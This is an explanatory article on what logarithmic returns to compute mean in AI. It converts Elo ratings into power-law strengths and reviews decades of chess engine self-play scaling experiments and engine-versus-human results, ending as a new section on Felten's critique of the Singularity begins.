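# Logarithmic returns to compute in AI: what the gains are worth

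## Logarithmic returns and the scales that performance is measured on

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. Developers use training compute once, to make the system. Running the system takes inference compute every time it works on a problem. Researchers have measured how performance changes as either kind grows, and in many fields they have found roughly logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points to a score.

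If a chess program gains 70 rating points when its computer doubles in speed, it gains roughly another 70 from a second doubling, but the second doubling takes twice as much extra hardware as the first. At that rate, ten doublings add 700 points and require 1,024 times the compute.

People disagree about whether this is a good return. Some focus on the 1,024-fold increase in compute and think the method is nearing its limits, while others focus on the 700-point gain, which is enough to score about 98% in a match against the old version, and see a huge improvement. Much of the dispute is about what a point on the vertical axis is worth, which takes a little mathematics to work out.

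### Two curves on three kinds of axes

A logarithmic return has the form S = a + b·log₁₀(C), where S is the score, C is compute and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. In a power law, Y = k·C^α, a tenfold increase in compute instead multiplies the result, Y, by a fixed factor of 10^α. Doubling the result takes twice the compute if α is 1 and four times the compute if α is 0.5. For quantities where lower is better, such as an error rate, α is negative.

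Some invented figures make the difference visible:

| Compute | Score (logarithmic return) | Output (power law) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 2 |
| 100 | 40 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 16 |

The score gains 10 points at every step, while the output doubles, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.30.

On linear axes, both curves rise steeply near the left edge and then seem to flatten, so a reader would struggle to tell the two shapes apart by eye. The score's first 10 points take 9 extra units of compute, and its last 10 take 9,000. The output's last doubling also takes 9,000.

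On a chart where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten (a "log-x" chart), the score becomes a straight line. The output doubles at every step, so it curves upward and looks like runaway growth. If the vertical axis is also logarithmic (a "log-log" chart), the output becomes a straight line with a slope of 0.30. The score curve flattens, because going from 20 to 30 is a 50% rise, while going from 50 to 60 is only a 20% rise.

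So a straight line on a chart means very little without the labels on both axes. The two columns are also more closely linked. Replacing each output with the number of doublings that produced it turns 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 into 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is a logarithmic return. The logarithm of any quantity that follows a power law shows a logarithmic return, and the standard chess rating is a logarithm of this kind.

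### Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strengths

The Elo rating takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master who devised it for American tournament chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. If one player stands D rating points above another, the stronger player's expected share is

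p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

On the Elo scale, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 64%, a lead of 200 raises it to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%.

Most of the formula follows from a simple rule about odds, which *Chess Ratings* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo course notes, explains. Suppose Anna beats a typical club player 75% of the time, odds of 3 to 1, and Ben beats the same player 60% of the time, odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing Anna's odds by Ben's gives 2 to 1, so Anna should beat Ben about 67% of the time. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, which is why only the difference between two ratings matters.

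The 400 in the Elo formula is a convention. The United States Chess Federation already sorted its players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a player one class above an opponent to score about 75% of the points. With 400 in the formula, a 200-point gap gives an expected share of 75.97%.

Undoing the logarithm converts a rating R into a strength of 10^(R/400). This gives the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths, and a player's expected share is that player's strength divided by the sum of both. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe an analogy they credit to the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each player holds a number of lottery tickets equal to their strength and a single draw from the pooled tickets decides the winner.

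On this picture, 400 extra rating points mean ten times as many tickets, so a player rated 2,800 has about 3,200 times as many as one rated 1,400. The higher-rated player is not "twice as good" in any useful sense, since adding 1,000 points to everybody would change the ratio of their ratings without changing any prediction. Doubling a player's tickets, however, always doubles the odds of beating any given opponent.

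### From Elo per doubling to an exponent

Suppose a program gains E rating points each time its compute doubles. After n doublings it has 2^n times the compute, its rating is nE points higher, and its strength has grown by a factor of 10^(nE/400). For strength to follow a power law in compute, that factor must equal (2^n)^α. Solving for the exponent gives

α = E / (400 × log₁₀ 2) = E / 120.4

The exponent does not depend on n, so it is the same at every scale. Saying that a rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute is equivalent to saying that strength rises as a power of compute.

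Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that researchers sometimes missed power laws in game-playing programs because they plotted Elo, where power laws appear as log-linear trends. They also show that when two versions of a program use computes C₁ and C₂, the first version's expected share of the points is 1/(1 + (C₂/C₁)^α), which depends on the two budgets only through their ratio.

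The table applies this to four slopes. In each row the opponent is the same program before the increase.

| Elo per doubling | Exponent α | Share of points after one doubling | Share after ten doublings (1,024 times the compute) | Compute multiple for ten times the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 53% | 76% | about 1,000,000 |
| 70 | 0.58 | 60% | 98% | about 50 |
| 120 | 1.00 | 67% | 99.9% | about 10 |
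| 250 | 2.08 | 81% | 99.99994% | about 3 |

All four rows show logarithmic returns in Elo, but improving the odds tenfold takes anywhere from 3 times to a million times as much compute. The word "logarithmic" leaves out the slope, which is the number that matters most. At 120.4 Elo per doubling of compute, the exponent is exactly 1 and the odds double too. With a steeper slope the odds grow faster than compute, and with a shallower one they grow more slowly. Neumann and Gros measured an exponent of 0.55 for training compute in the board games Connect Four and Pentago, or about 66 Elo per doubling. From another researcher's results on the game Hex, they derived an exponent of roughly 1.3, or about 157 Elo per doubling.

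The share of points behaves differently again, because it can't exceed 100%. At 70 Elo per doubling, the first five doublings raise the program's share against its old self from 50% to 88%, the next five raise it to 98%, and five more add less than two percentage points. Over those last five doublings, Elo keeps rising at the same rate and the odds go from about 56 to 1 to more than 400 to 1, but a chart of the share would show almost no progress.

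The figures for ten doublings call for some caution because they assume that the logarithms of the odds add up along a chain of players. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, for example, then A must beat C at 4 to 1. Real games don't always follow this rule. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) constructs a case with three players in which the first beats both of the others by a little and the second beats the third by a lot. Elo ratings fitted to those results can rank the second player highest, even though that player loses to the first more often than not. Some video games, such as StarCraft II, have cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ten measured gains of 70 points are therefore good evidence about each step but weaker evidence about a match between the first version and the last.

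Ratings in human chess have also been miscalibrated. According to *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation FIDE, results from 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 did not follow the table of expected scores in FIDE's rating regulations. FIDE compressed the entire rating system on 1 March 2024 so that results would match the table again. Performance also has a ceiling in any game with a perfect strategy. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found a clean logarithmic trend that held until their programs came close to perfect play, then flattened.

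### What repetition does to a small edge

A 53% or 60% share of the points is a modest advantage in a single game, but it can be decisive over many. If games are independent and there are no draws, a player with a 60% chance of winning each game will win a majority of 100 games about 97% of the time. A player with a 53% chance will do so about 69% of the time, tie about 7% of the time, and lose about 24% of the time.

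A longer match favours the better side because its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the scatter due to luck grows only with the square root of that number. *How to Choose a Champion* uses this difference to work out how long a sports season must be before the best team comes first. Over 100 games, the 60% player expects to finish 10 wins above half, with a typical scatter of about 5, so only quite bad luck would prevent a majority. The 53% player expects to finish only 3 wins above half, with the same scatter. Over 1,000 games, the 53% player expects to finish 30 wins above half, with a scatter of about 16, which raises the chance of a majority to 97%. A player with about a third of the edge therefore needs roughly ten times as many games to be equally likely to win a majority.

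Tennis has this enlargement built into its rules. A player needs at least four points, and a lead of two, to take a game. Peña, Das and Wu (2026), in *Game, Set, Match*, derive the chance of winning a game for a server who wins each point with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p:

p⁴ + 4p⁴q + 10p⁴q² + 20p³q³ × p²/(p² + q²)

The first three terms cover games won in four, five and six points, and the last covers games that reach three points each and continue until one player leads by two. A player with a 60% chance of winning each point has a 74% chance of winning the game, and a player with a 53% chance has a 57% chance. Games make up sets and sets make up a match, and each layer enlarges the edge further. Peña and colleagues find that a best-of-five-sets match is comparable to a plain best-of-45-games contest with a tie-break.

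In professional sports leagues, the better team often has only a small edge. *How often does the best team win?* (2017) estimates the chance that the better of two randomly chosen teams wins a single game on neutral ground. The median is 67% in American professional basketball, 64% in American football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. These chances correspond to Elo leads of about 120 points in basketball and 40 in baseball.

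Draws complicate the arithmetic considerably in chess. A 60% share of the points may come from 60 wins and 40 losses per hundred games, or from 20 wins, 80 draws and no losses. A player who never loses is practically certain to win a 100-game match, since a single win is enough. Elo ratings alone don't distinguish these cases, so the online *Elo Win Probability Calculator* takes the chance of a draw as a separate input.

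The assumption that games are independent matters even more. Parshakov (2026), in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, studied 72,576 maps of professional Counter-Strike, a team shooting game where each map consists of many short rounds. A team that wins a round earns money for better weapons in the next, so wins cluster. When every pair of trials has a correlation of ρ, N trials carry only as much information as N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones. Parshakov estimates ρ at about 0.074, so a 15-round half carries only as much information as 7.35 independent rounds.

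With the same correlation, a match of 100 games would be about as informative as 12 independent games, and the 60% player's chance of winning a majority would drop from 97% to around 75%. Nothing suggests that chess programs have this particular correlation. But two programs that choose their moves without randomness and start from the same position would replay one game a hundred times, so the games after the first would add no information.

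### Is a logarithmic return a poor return?

The case for pessimism starts from the fact that if a score rises with the logarithm of compute, the compute needed rises exponentially with the score. Computer scientists usually take exponential growth in the resources required as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least by the method in hand. Such growth is typical of brute force. For example, guessing a password by trying every combination multiplies the work by the size of the alphabet for each extra character. Faster chips and more efficient programs don't solve this if they only reduce the resources needed by a constant factor, because each further gain still requires a fixed multiple of the resources used for the last. Ord has made a version of this argument against scaling language models.

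Most people who reject the conclusion still accept the logarithmic curve. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into it. He claimed that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He did not measure that value, and he runs a company that depends on such investment, so the claim needs independent evidence.

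Its underlying logic is sound, however. Fogelson and colleagues observe that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models in the right order, and that the size of the gaps between scores then need not mean anything. A transformation that keeps the order, such as converting Elo to strength, can turn a logarithmic return into a power law without changing the result of any game. On this view, "linear gain" has no practical meaning until somebody ties the unit to an outcome that people care about.

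If Elo is an arbitrary unit, so is Bradley–Terry strength, and anyone can make a slow-growing curve look steep by exponentiating it. A thousandfold advantage in strength is worth nothing to a player who only wanted a program that could beat her at home and already has one. The pessimist can also accept strength as the right unit and still argue that returns diminish. At 70 Elo per doubling of compute, 1,024 times the compute gives about 56 times the strength, so each further unit of compute adds less strength than the one before. Strength grows faster than compute only above about 120 Elo per doubling.

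The shape of the curve does not determine how much money each doubling of compute costs. Doubling a chess program's thinking time from one second to two costs almost nothing, while doubling the largest data centre costs billions, even if both add the same number of points.

The reward for better performance can matter as much as the cost of the compute. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best on some metric. If the buyer's test has no noise, a model with even the slightest lead wins the whole contract. If the test is a single noisy game, a program with 20 extra Elo points can expect to win 53% of such contracts. Whether that justifies twice the compute depends on what a contract pays.

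## Chess engines against themselves: Elo per doubling of search

For more than forty years, chess programmers have measured how much extra compute improves play, mostly with self-play matches, in which a program plays a copy of itself that has less time or searches less deeply. Both sides have the same knowledge of chess, so a lopsided score must come from the extra search.

A chess engine chooses its move by searching a tree. It tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on, and an evaluation function scores the position at the end of each line. The engine then works backwards, assuming that each side will pick its best option. One move by one side is a ply, and each position the engine examines is a node. A middlegame position offers roughly 30 legal moves, so a naive search would examine roughly 30 times as many nodes for every extra ply. Alpha-beta search avoids most of that work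 by skipping lines that can't affect the choice. For example, once it finds a reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes how early versions of Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, combined this search with handwritten evaluation rules. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network but still uses alpha-beta.

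Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, used a branching factor of 5.5, meaning each extra ply multiplied the number of nodes searched by 5.5. That is about 2.46 doublings, so 100 Elo per doubling equals about 250 Elo per ply.

The conversion doesn't apply to modern engines, which cut most lines short and follow a few much further. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of the project's own tests, version 17.1 examined about 357,000 nodes to reach depth 20 from the starting position and 6.1 million to reach depth 30. Each extra ply multiplied the node count by only 1.33 on average, or 0.4 of a doubling. Elo per doubling is therefore safer for comparing engines of different periods.

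### Straight lines from short matches

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the early published experiments. In 1982 Thompson reported 100 games between versions of Belle one ply apart, at depths from 3 to 8 plies. Each extra ply added 246 Elo on average, and the gain did not decline at any depth. A year later, Condon and Thompson played every version from 4 to 9 plies against every other, 300 games in all. They found an average gain of 217 Elo per ply, with a slight hint of smaller gains from 6 plies onwards. Other teams later found gains of between 195 and 232 Elo per ply with the programs Hitech, Lotech, Phoenix and The Turk.

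Two experiments measured the gain per doubling directly. In 1988 the Szabos ran 6,882 games of their program TechMate on two Atari home computers and found that it gained 156 Elo per doubling of thinking time. In 1994 Mysliwietz reported that Zugzwang, a program that could spread its search over many processors, gained 109 Elo per doubling of speed. The gain showed no sign of flattening across nine successive doublings, though he ran only 450 games.

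These nearly straight lines were a surprise, because almost everybody had expected the gains to shrink as search got deeper. But the matches were very short. The 5-ply Belle beat the 4-ply Belle by 14.5 points to 5.5 over 20 games, a share of 72.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 168 Elo. Heinz estimates the standard error of a share w over n games as √(w(1 − w)/n), which is 10 percentage points here. The 95% range for the true share is therefore 53% to 92%, which corresponds to a gap of about 20 to 430 Elo.

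Twenty-game matches were too short to detect any decline in returns. Heinz concluded that none of the seven experiments had enough games per match for a confident measurement. TechMate played many games in total, but its smallest match had only 32, and the Szabos played too few at long thinking times. Heinz estimated that detecting diminishing returns would require a minimum of about 1,000 games per match.

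### Heinz's 17,150 games

Heinz then ran an experiment of that size with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial engines of the time. In a calibration match of 2,500 games between identical copies, White took 51.4% of the points. In seven further matches, one copy searched a ply deeper than the other. The engines played each randomly chosen opening twice, swapping colours for the second game.

| Depths in plies | Games | Wins for deeper copy | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
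|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain from a ply fell by about half over the range. With 95% confidence, the gaps in the last three matches were smaller than those in the first two. Heinz could not say how fast the gain declined, and he tested only one program.

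As the search depths increased, the shallower copy's share of wins stayed near 11%, while draws replaced some of the deeper copy's wins.

### The curve in stronger engines

Most later measurements come from hobbyists. Their samples are often larger than those in the early research papers, but nobody has reviewed their methods, and hardware, openings and time limits differ from test to test.

In a 2013 test of Houdini 3, then a leading commercial engine, going from 2,000 to 4,000 nodes a move added 303 Elo. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 added 156, and going from 2 million to 4 million added 79. The exponent from the previous section fell from 2.5 to 0.66 over that range. At 120 Elo per doubling, the odds of winning double along with compute. Houdini's gain dropped below that level somewhere between half a million and a million nodes a move.

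Andreas Strangmüller's 2016 test of another engine, Komodo 9.3, used 3,000 games for each of eight successive doublings. Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* reproduces the results. The first doubling, from 10 seconds a game to 20, added 144 Elo. The last, from about 21 minutes to 43, added 51. (Both sides also got a small increment for each move.)

Another hobbyist's tests, finished in October 2021 after 35,750 games, compared engines of very different strength at the same thinking times.

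| Engine (approximate rating) | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 (2,700) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| Stockfish 11 (3,500) | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 (3,650) | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 14 (3,700) | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

Fruit's Elo gain per doubling barely changes over this range, so its returns are logarithmic. The stronger engines gain less from each doubling and their curves flatten more quickly, so their Elo grows more slowly than the logarithm of compute.

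The lowest figures are also the least reliable, because each comes from only 100 games. One hobbyist found that Stockfish 8 gained 14 Elo when its time went from 45 to 90 seconds. Blass (2018), in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, cites a match between Stockfish at 102 million nodes a move and Stockfish at 51 million. The larger search won 11 games, lost 3 and drew 86, a gain of about 28 Elo, but Blass thought 100 games were too few for a good estimate.

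At the low end of the scale, returns rise before they fall. In the data that Blass cites, Stockfish gained 40 Elo from doubling 100 nodes to 200, and 286 from doubling 3,125 to 6,250. Kai Laskos, another forum member, replied that the first figure means little because Stockfish counts nodes coarsely and overruns its limit by about 1,000. He repeated the test with Critter 1.6, an engine that obeys its node limit, playing 4,000 games per match. Critter gained 108 Elo from 100 to 200 nodes, 404 from 800 to 1,600, and 201 from 25,600 to 51,200. So the rise seems to be real, at least in Critter, and extrapolating a straight line from either end of the curve would be badly misleading.

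Nearly all of these tests double the thinking time. Doubling the number of processors adds somewhat less Elo, because the processors partly duplicate each other's work. In an older Stockfish test, eight times the thinking time added 218 Elo, while eight parallel threads in the original time added 179.

### What draws do to the rating

Three explanations of the flattening are common. The engines may have fewer mistakes left to correct. Draws may be hiding real improvement. Self-play may also exaggerate the differences between copies, which would make the whole curve unreliable.

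The effect of draws is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the better player wins four decisive games for every one it loses, however many games are drawn. If no games are drawn, it takes 80% of the points, which is a lead of 241 Elo. If half are drawn, its share drops to 65% and its lead to 108 Elo. If 90% are drawn, its share drops to 53% and its lead to 21 Elo.

Adam Hair tested how much this matters with the engine Gaviota and posted the results in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. He doubled the search at budgets from 2,000 to 128,000 nodes a move and calculated each gain twice, once in the normal way and once from decisive games alone. The second calculation can also be done for Fritz 6 and Komodo 9.3, using their win and loss rates.

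| Engine and step | Elo gain, all games | Elo gain, decisive games only |
|---|---|---|
| Gaviota, 2,000 to 4,000 nodes | 194 | 265 |
| Gaviota, 128,000 to 256,000 nodes | 124 | 245 |
| Fritz 6, 5 to 6 plies | 159 | 250 |
| Fritz 6, 11 to 12 plies | 84 | 191 |
| Komodo 9.3, first doubling | 144 | 355 |
| Komodo 9.3, eighth doubling | 51 | 254 |

For Gaviota, draws explain nearly all the flattening. The normal figure falls by 36%, while the figure without draws falls by 8%. The corresponding falls are 65% and 28% for Komodo, and 47% and 24% for Fritz. Draws account for much of the decline in those two engines, but the deeper searcher's advantage in decisive games also shrinks.

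The draws are not merely a fault in the measurement, because chess itself is drawish, as H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, pointed out in the same thread as Hair. Above a certain quality of play, a side may be able to draw however much better its opponent is. If so, each doubling is less and less useful to somebody who needs a win from the normal starting position, and the low Elo figure correctly reflects that.

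An Elo lead gives a better chance of winning a long match when many games are drawn. After Komodo's eighth doubling, the copy with twice the search had a 51-point lead. It won 19% of the games, lost 4.4% and drew the rest. Over 100 independent games, it would finish about 15 wins ahead on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so its chance of winning the match is above 99%. With the same lead in a game without draws, a player would win a majority of 100 games about 92% of the time.

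### Starting from unbalanced positions

Muller suggested starting test games from positions close to the line between a win and a draw, so that even slightly better play would change the result. Engine testers have since done much the same. Stefan Pohl, who runs a hobbyist rating list, compiles sets of "UHO" (unbalanced human openings) in which White has a clear advantage, and the Stockfish project uses such openings in many of its tests.

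The engines play each position twice, swapping colours for fairness. If White wins both games, the pair is tied. An engine wins the pair by winning with White and drawing with Black or, more rarely, by winning both games. Stockfish scales its evaluation so that a "one pawn" advantage means a 50% chance of winning in its own test games. When the evaluation is near one pawn, a single better move can change the result.

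This method gives the best current measurement of what time is worth to Stockfish. In the Stockfish tests, version 17 played version 14, which received the same time, four times, six times or eight times as much. Each match had 35,840 pairs of games, so sampling error is small. The project ran the whole series with two base times and two sets of openings. The drop in version 17's lead shows how much version 14 gained from its extra time:

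| Base time per game | Openings | Elo per doubling, 1× to 4× time | Elo for the doubling from 4× to 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | balanced | 49 | 26 |
| 10 seconds | unbalanced | 62 | 59 |
| 60 seconds | balanced | 26 | 12 |
| 60 seconds | unbalanced | 38 | 42 |

The Elo gain per doubling of search halves within three doublings on balanced openings but hardly changes on unbalanced ones. The gain on unbalanced openings still falls from about 60 Elo to about 40 between the two base times, but most of the rapid decline comes from the choice of starting positions.

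The project also scores these matches by comparing pairs won with pairs lost, counting a double win twice. It calls this measure "normalized game pair Elo" and finds it nearly independent of the openings. The smallest gain in the table, 12 Elo, came from doubling version 14's compute. Before that doubling, version 17 won about 10 pairs by this count for every pair it lost, and afterwards it won 3 for every loss. A doubling that looks almost worthless in Elo therefore improved version 14's odds in decisive pairs by a factor of 3.4.

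Both numbers describe the same games, and 92% of the pairs in the second match were tied. Extra compute adds little if the payoff depends on total points, but if only decisive pairs count, the odds of winning grow faster than the compute.

Stockfish's release notes now give results in both Elo and game pairs. Stockfish 18 gains "up to 46" Elo over version 17, which would mean scoring about 57% of the points against it, and wins four times as many game pairs as it loses.

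Careful players would seldom reach many of the unbalanced positions in these tests, and a rating from them can't be compared with a rating from ordinary openings. At equal times and a base of 60 seconds, version 17 led version 14 by 72 Elo on balanced openings and by 164 on unbalanced ones. The engine whose time varied was also an older one. The newest version tested directly is 17.1, which gained 29 Elo, give or take 4, from a 20% time advantage. Version 5, a far weaker engine, gained 31 from the same advantage, though with a wider margin of error.

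### Are engines close to perfect play?

Chess, like Connect Four, has a ceiling at perfect play. If an engine could score 25% against a perfect opponent, that opponent would be only 191 Elo stronger, and all further doublings of search together could gain the engine at most that much.

Hobbyists have tried to estimate the maximum rating an engine can reach by extrapolating these gains. *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a forum post signed Kai, fits Komodo 5's gain per doubling with the formula 107 × t^(−0.20), where t is the thinking time per move in seconds. Each doubling then adds about 87% as much as the one before. All the doublings from one second to infinity add up to 107/(1 − 0.87), or roughly 820 Elo, which put Komodo's limit near a rating of 4,000. In the thread *Doubling of time control*, Laskos extrapolated similarly from the Komodo 9.3 results and concluded that at a rating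 of 3,700 to 3,800 a further doubling would add nothing and every self-play game would end in a draw.

These calculations estimate where one program stops improving against itself, which may be well short of perfect chess. Both copies share any blind spot in the engine's evaluation, so they may draw endlessly against each other. In the Stockfish tests on balanced openings with a base of 60 seconds, version 14 gained only 12 Elo from its last doubling. It was still making mistakes that a better program could exploit, and extra search was correcting them only slowly. Even with eight times as much time as version 17, it lost three game pairs for every one it won. The Stockfish project estimates that version 14 needs about 6 times as much time to match version 17 in fast games, and about 16 times as much in slower ones.

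Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, claims that top engines now gain "almost 0" Elo from doubled speed, down from about 70. He offers no measurements, and the Stockfish figures above are greater than zero at the time limits tested. In an earlier thread, *The Stockfish ELO problem*, one member took Stockfish's small gains as a sign that it was closer to perfection than Komodo, since an engine that always finds the best move gains nothing from more time. But an engine can also gain nothing from more time when it is far from perfect. Blass describes an imaginary game in which working out the winner takes 24 hours of calculation, so an engine given two hours instead of one would play no better.

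Another way to look for saturation is to count how often an engine's preferred move changes as it searches deeper. If deeper search stopped helping, these changes should become rare. Heinz reports that in 1997 Hyatt and Newborn ran the engine Crafty to 14 plies on 347 positions, and that from 9 plies onwards about 15% to 17% of the searches still switched to a new best move at each ply. Heinz's own program, DarkThought, switched in roughly 15% of searches even at 16 plies. These results are evidence against early saturation, but the engines were far weaker than today's, and a new move is not always a better one.

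### Does self-play exaggerate the gains?

Many chess programmers believe that self-play overstates the value of search. The deeper copy finds nearly everything its opponent finds and a little more, and the shallower copy has no different chess knowledge to make up for it. Against an unrelated engine, some of the extra depth might not help.

Such a bias would raise the whole curve. It could explain the flattening only if the exaggeration shrank as the searches got longer, and none of these experiments has shown that it does.

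The Stockfish project's data allow a rough check on whether self-play exaggerates the gain from extra time. In one set of tests, a version played against itself with a 20% time advantage. In another, the project entered versions 7 to 15 in a single tournament, each at normal time and again with the 20% advantage, which measured the gain against a whole field. Across those nine versions, the average gain was 32 Elo in self-play and 35 in the tournament on unbalanced openings. If the two sets of tests used similar time limits, self-play did not exaggerate the gain.

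The gains per doubling follow a similar pattern. Stockfish 14 gained 15 to 38 Elo per doubling against itself in the 2021 hobbyist tests, and 12 to 26 against version 17 on balanced openings with the 60-second base. Thinking times in the two sets of tests were in much the same range.

However, all the opponents in these comparisons were other versions of Stockfish, which share much of its search and evaluation. The tests can't rule out a larger exaggeration against players that approach chess in a completely different way.

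## Chess engines against human champions

For about forty years, programmers also tested their machines against human players. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan puts a master at 2200 on the human rating scale and a grandmaster at 2500. Only 11 people had reached 2800 when he wrote.

### From club player to champion

Chess programs entered the human range by 1957 at the latest, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, though the group could not trace the sources behind the early ratings. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 points to 1.5. The timeline in *Chess and Informatics* lists the program's one win as the first by a computer over a master. In 1988 the machine Deep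 Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, and it later earned a rating of 2552.

At that point experts disagreed sharply about what more compute would do. Regan describes two forecasts from 1990. After extensive self-play experiments, Hans Berliner's group concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". Deep Thought's builders projected that searching 14 or 15 plies would give a rating of 3400. Their machine became IBM's Deep Blue, whose strength fell between the two forecasts.

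Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in 1996 and beat him by 3.5–2.5 in 1997. The 1997 match is usually taken as the point when machines overtook people, but a one-point margin over six games is weak evidence. AI Impacts warns that the result doesn't show Deep Blue was the better player overall. Regan used a later engine to rate the quality of both sides' moves. Deep Blue's moves rated 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, each give or take about 200, so by this measure it played no better in the match it won. Kasparov's moves rated about 2600 both times.

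A single close match mattered less as the rating gap between programs and champions grew. The best programs had been gaining about 50 rating points a year. The table shows how gains at that pace would affect a contest with a champion whose rating stays constant.

| Engine's lead | Years after drawing level | Odds for the engine | Engine's expected share | Champion's points per 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
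| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 36 |
| 400 | 8 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 9 |
| 800 | 16 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 1 |

The Elo formula gives a player with an 800-point lead an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or 99.0% of the points. An engine 400 points behind the champion is expected to score 9%, and an engine 400 points ahead 91%. An engine that gains 50 points a year on the champion goes from the first position to the second in 16 years, and half of the rise in its expected score happens in the middle six.

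Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other engines in 2003. In 2005 the engine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's leading grandmasters, by 5.5–0.5. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. By 2009 a program running on a phone could score 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament, though against weaker players.

### New programs on old computers

Both hardware and software improved over those decades. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tries to separate their effects by running a modern program, Stockfish 8, at the speeds of older computers. At the speed of a 1997 home computer, the engine still had a rating of about 3000. It matched Kasparov's 2850 at the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a chip from 1994. If those figures are right, Stockfish 8 running on a home computer in 1997 could have been expected to score about 70% of the points against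 Kasparov.

The experiment simulated old computers by capping the number of positions that Stockfish could search. The capped engine played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older engines with known ratings. Old benchmarks were used to convert positions searched to millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and MIPS to a calendar year. Stockfish needed 68 MIPS to reach Kasparov's level, and a 486 could run at about 70. At full speed, roughly 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3400, and it lost about 52 points with each halving of compute.

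Each conversion adds some error. The author estimates the uncertainty at 20% to 50% for compute and up to two years for the dates. The engine also had modern amounts of memory in every test. Its ratings came from games between engines, and such ratings are only loosely connected to the human scale.

The post's figures for the 3000 level also don't quite agree. One is a few thousand MIPS, and the other is half the compute of a 200 MHz Pentium, which could not have exceeded 400 MIPS. The author repeated the experiment in 2021 and got different numbers but the same general picture. In practice, nobody in 1994 could easily have written Stockfish, because its developers refined it through huge numbers of test games on modern machines.

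Games between old and new engines support the same conclusion, though. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a then-current engine on a smartphone decisively beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

Another hobbyist counted how many positions an engine needs to search to reach human levels. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* covers more than 110,000 games with Stockfish 13 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine inspired by DeepMind's AlphaZero. To connect the results to human ratings, the hobbyist used an older engine, Fruit 2.2.1, rated 2830 on a Swedish list calibrated with games against people.

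Stockfish overtook Fruit while examining fewer than 100,000 positions a move, which takes a modern computer a fraction of a second. It needed fewer than 1,000 to beat a good club player. Leela played above 2200, a master's level, when it could examine only one position a move and so could not look ahead. With 100 positions it reached about 3000. Leela's search is roughly a thousand times slower per position, so its lower counts don't mean it uses less compute.

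The tester mistakenly compares these figures with "200 million nodes/move" for Deep Blue. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second, as Coding Horror's *Chess* correctly states, which comes to about 36 billion per move at the usual tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours. Stockfish 13 therefore reached a similar level with at least 360,000 times fewer positions, rather than 2,000. Part of the difference arises because much of Deep Blue's search went to bad moves that later programs skip.

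### Felten's straight line

In January 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used this history to question the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will explode once machines can design better machines. He did so in a series of posts for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy.

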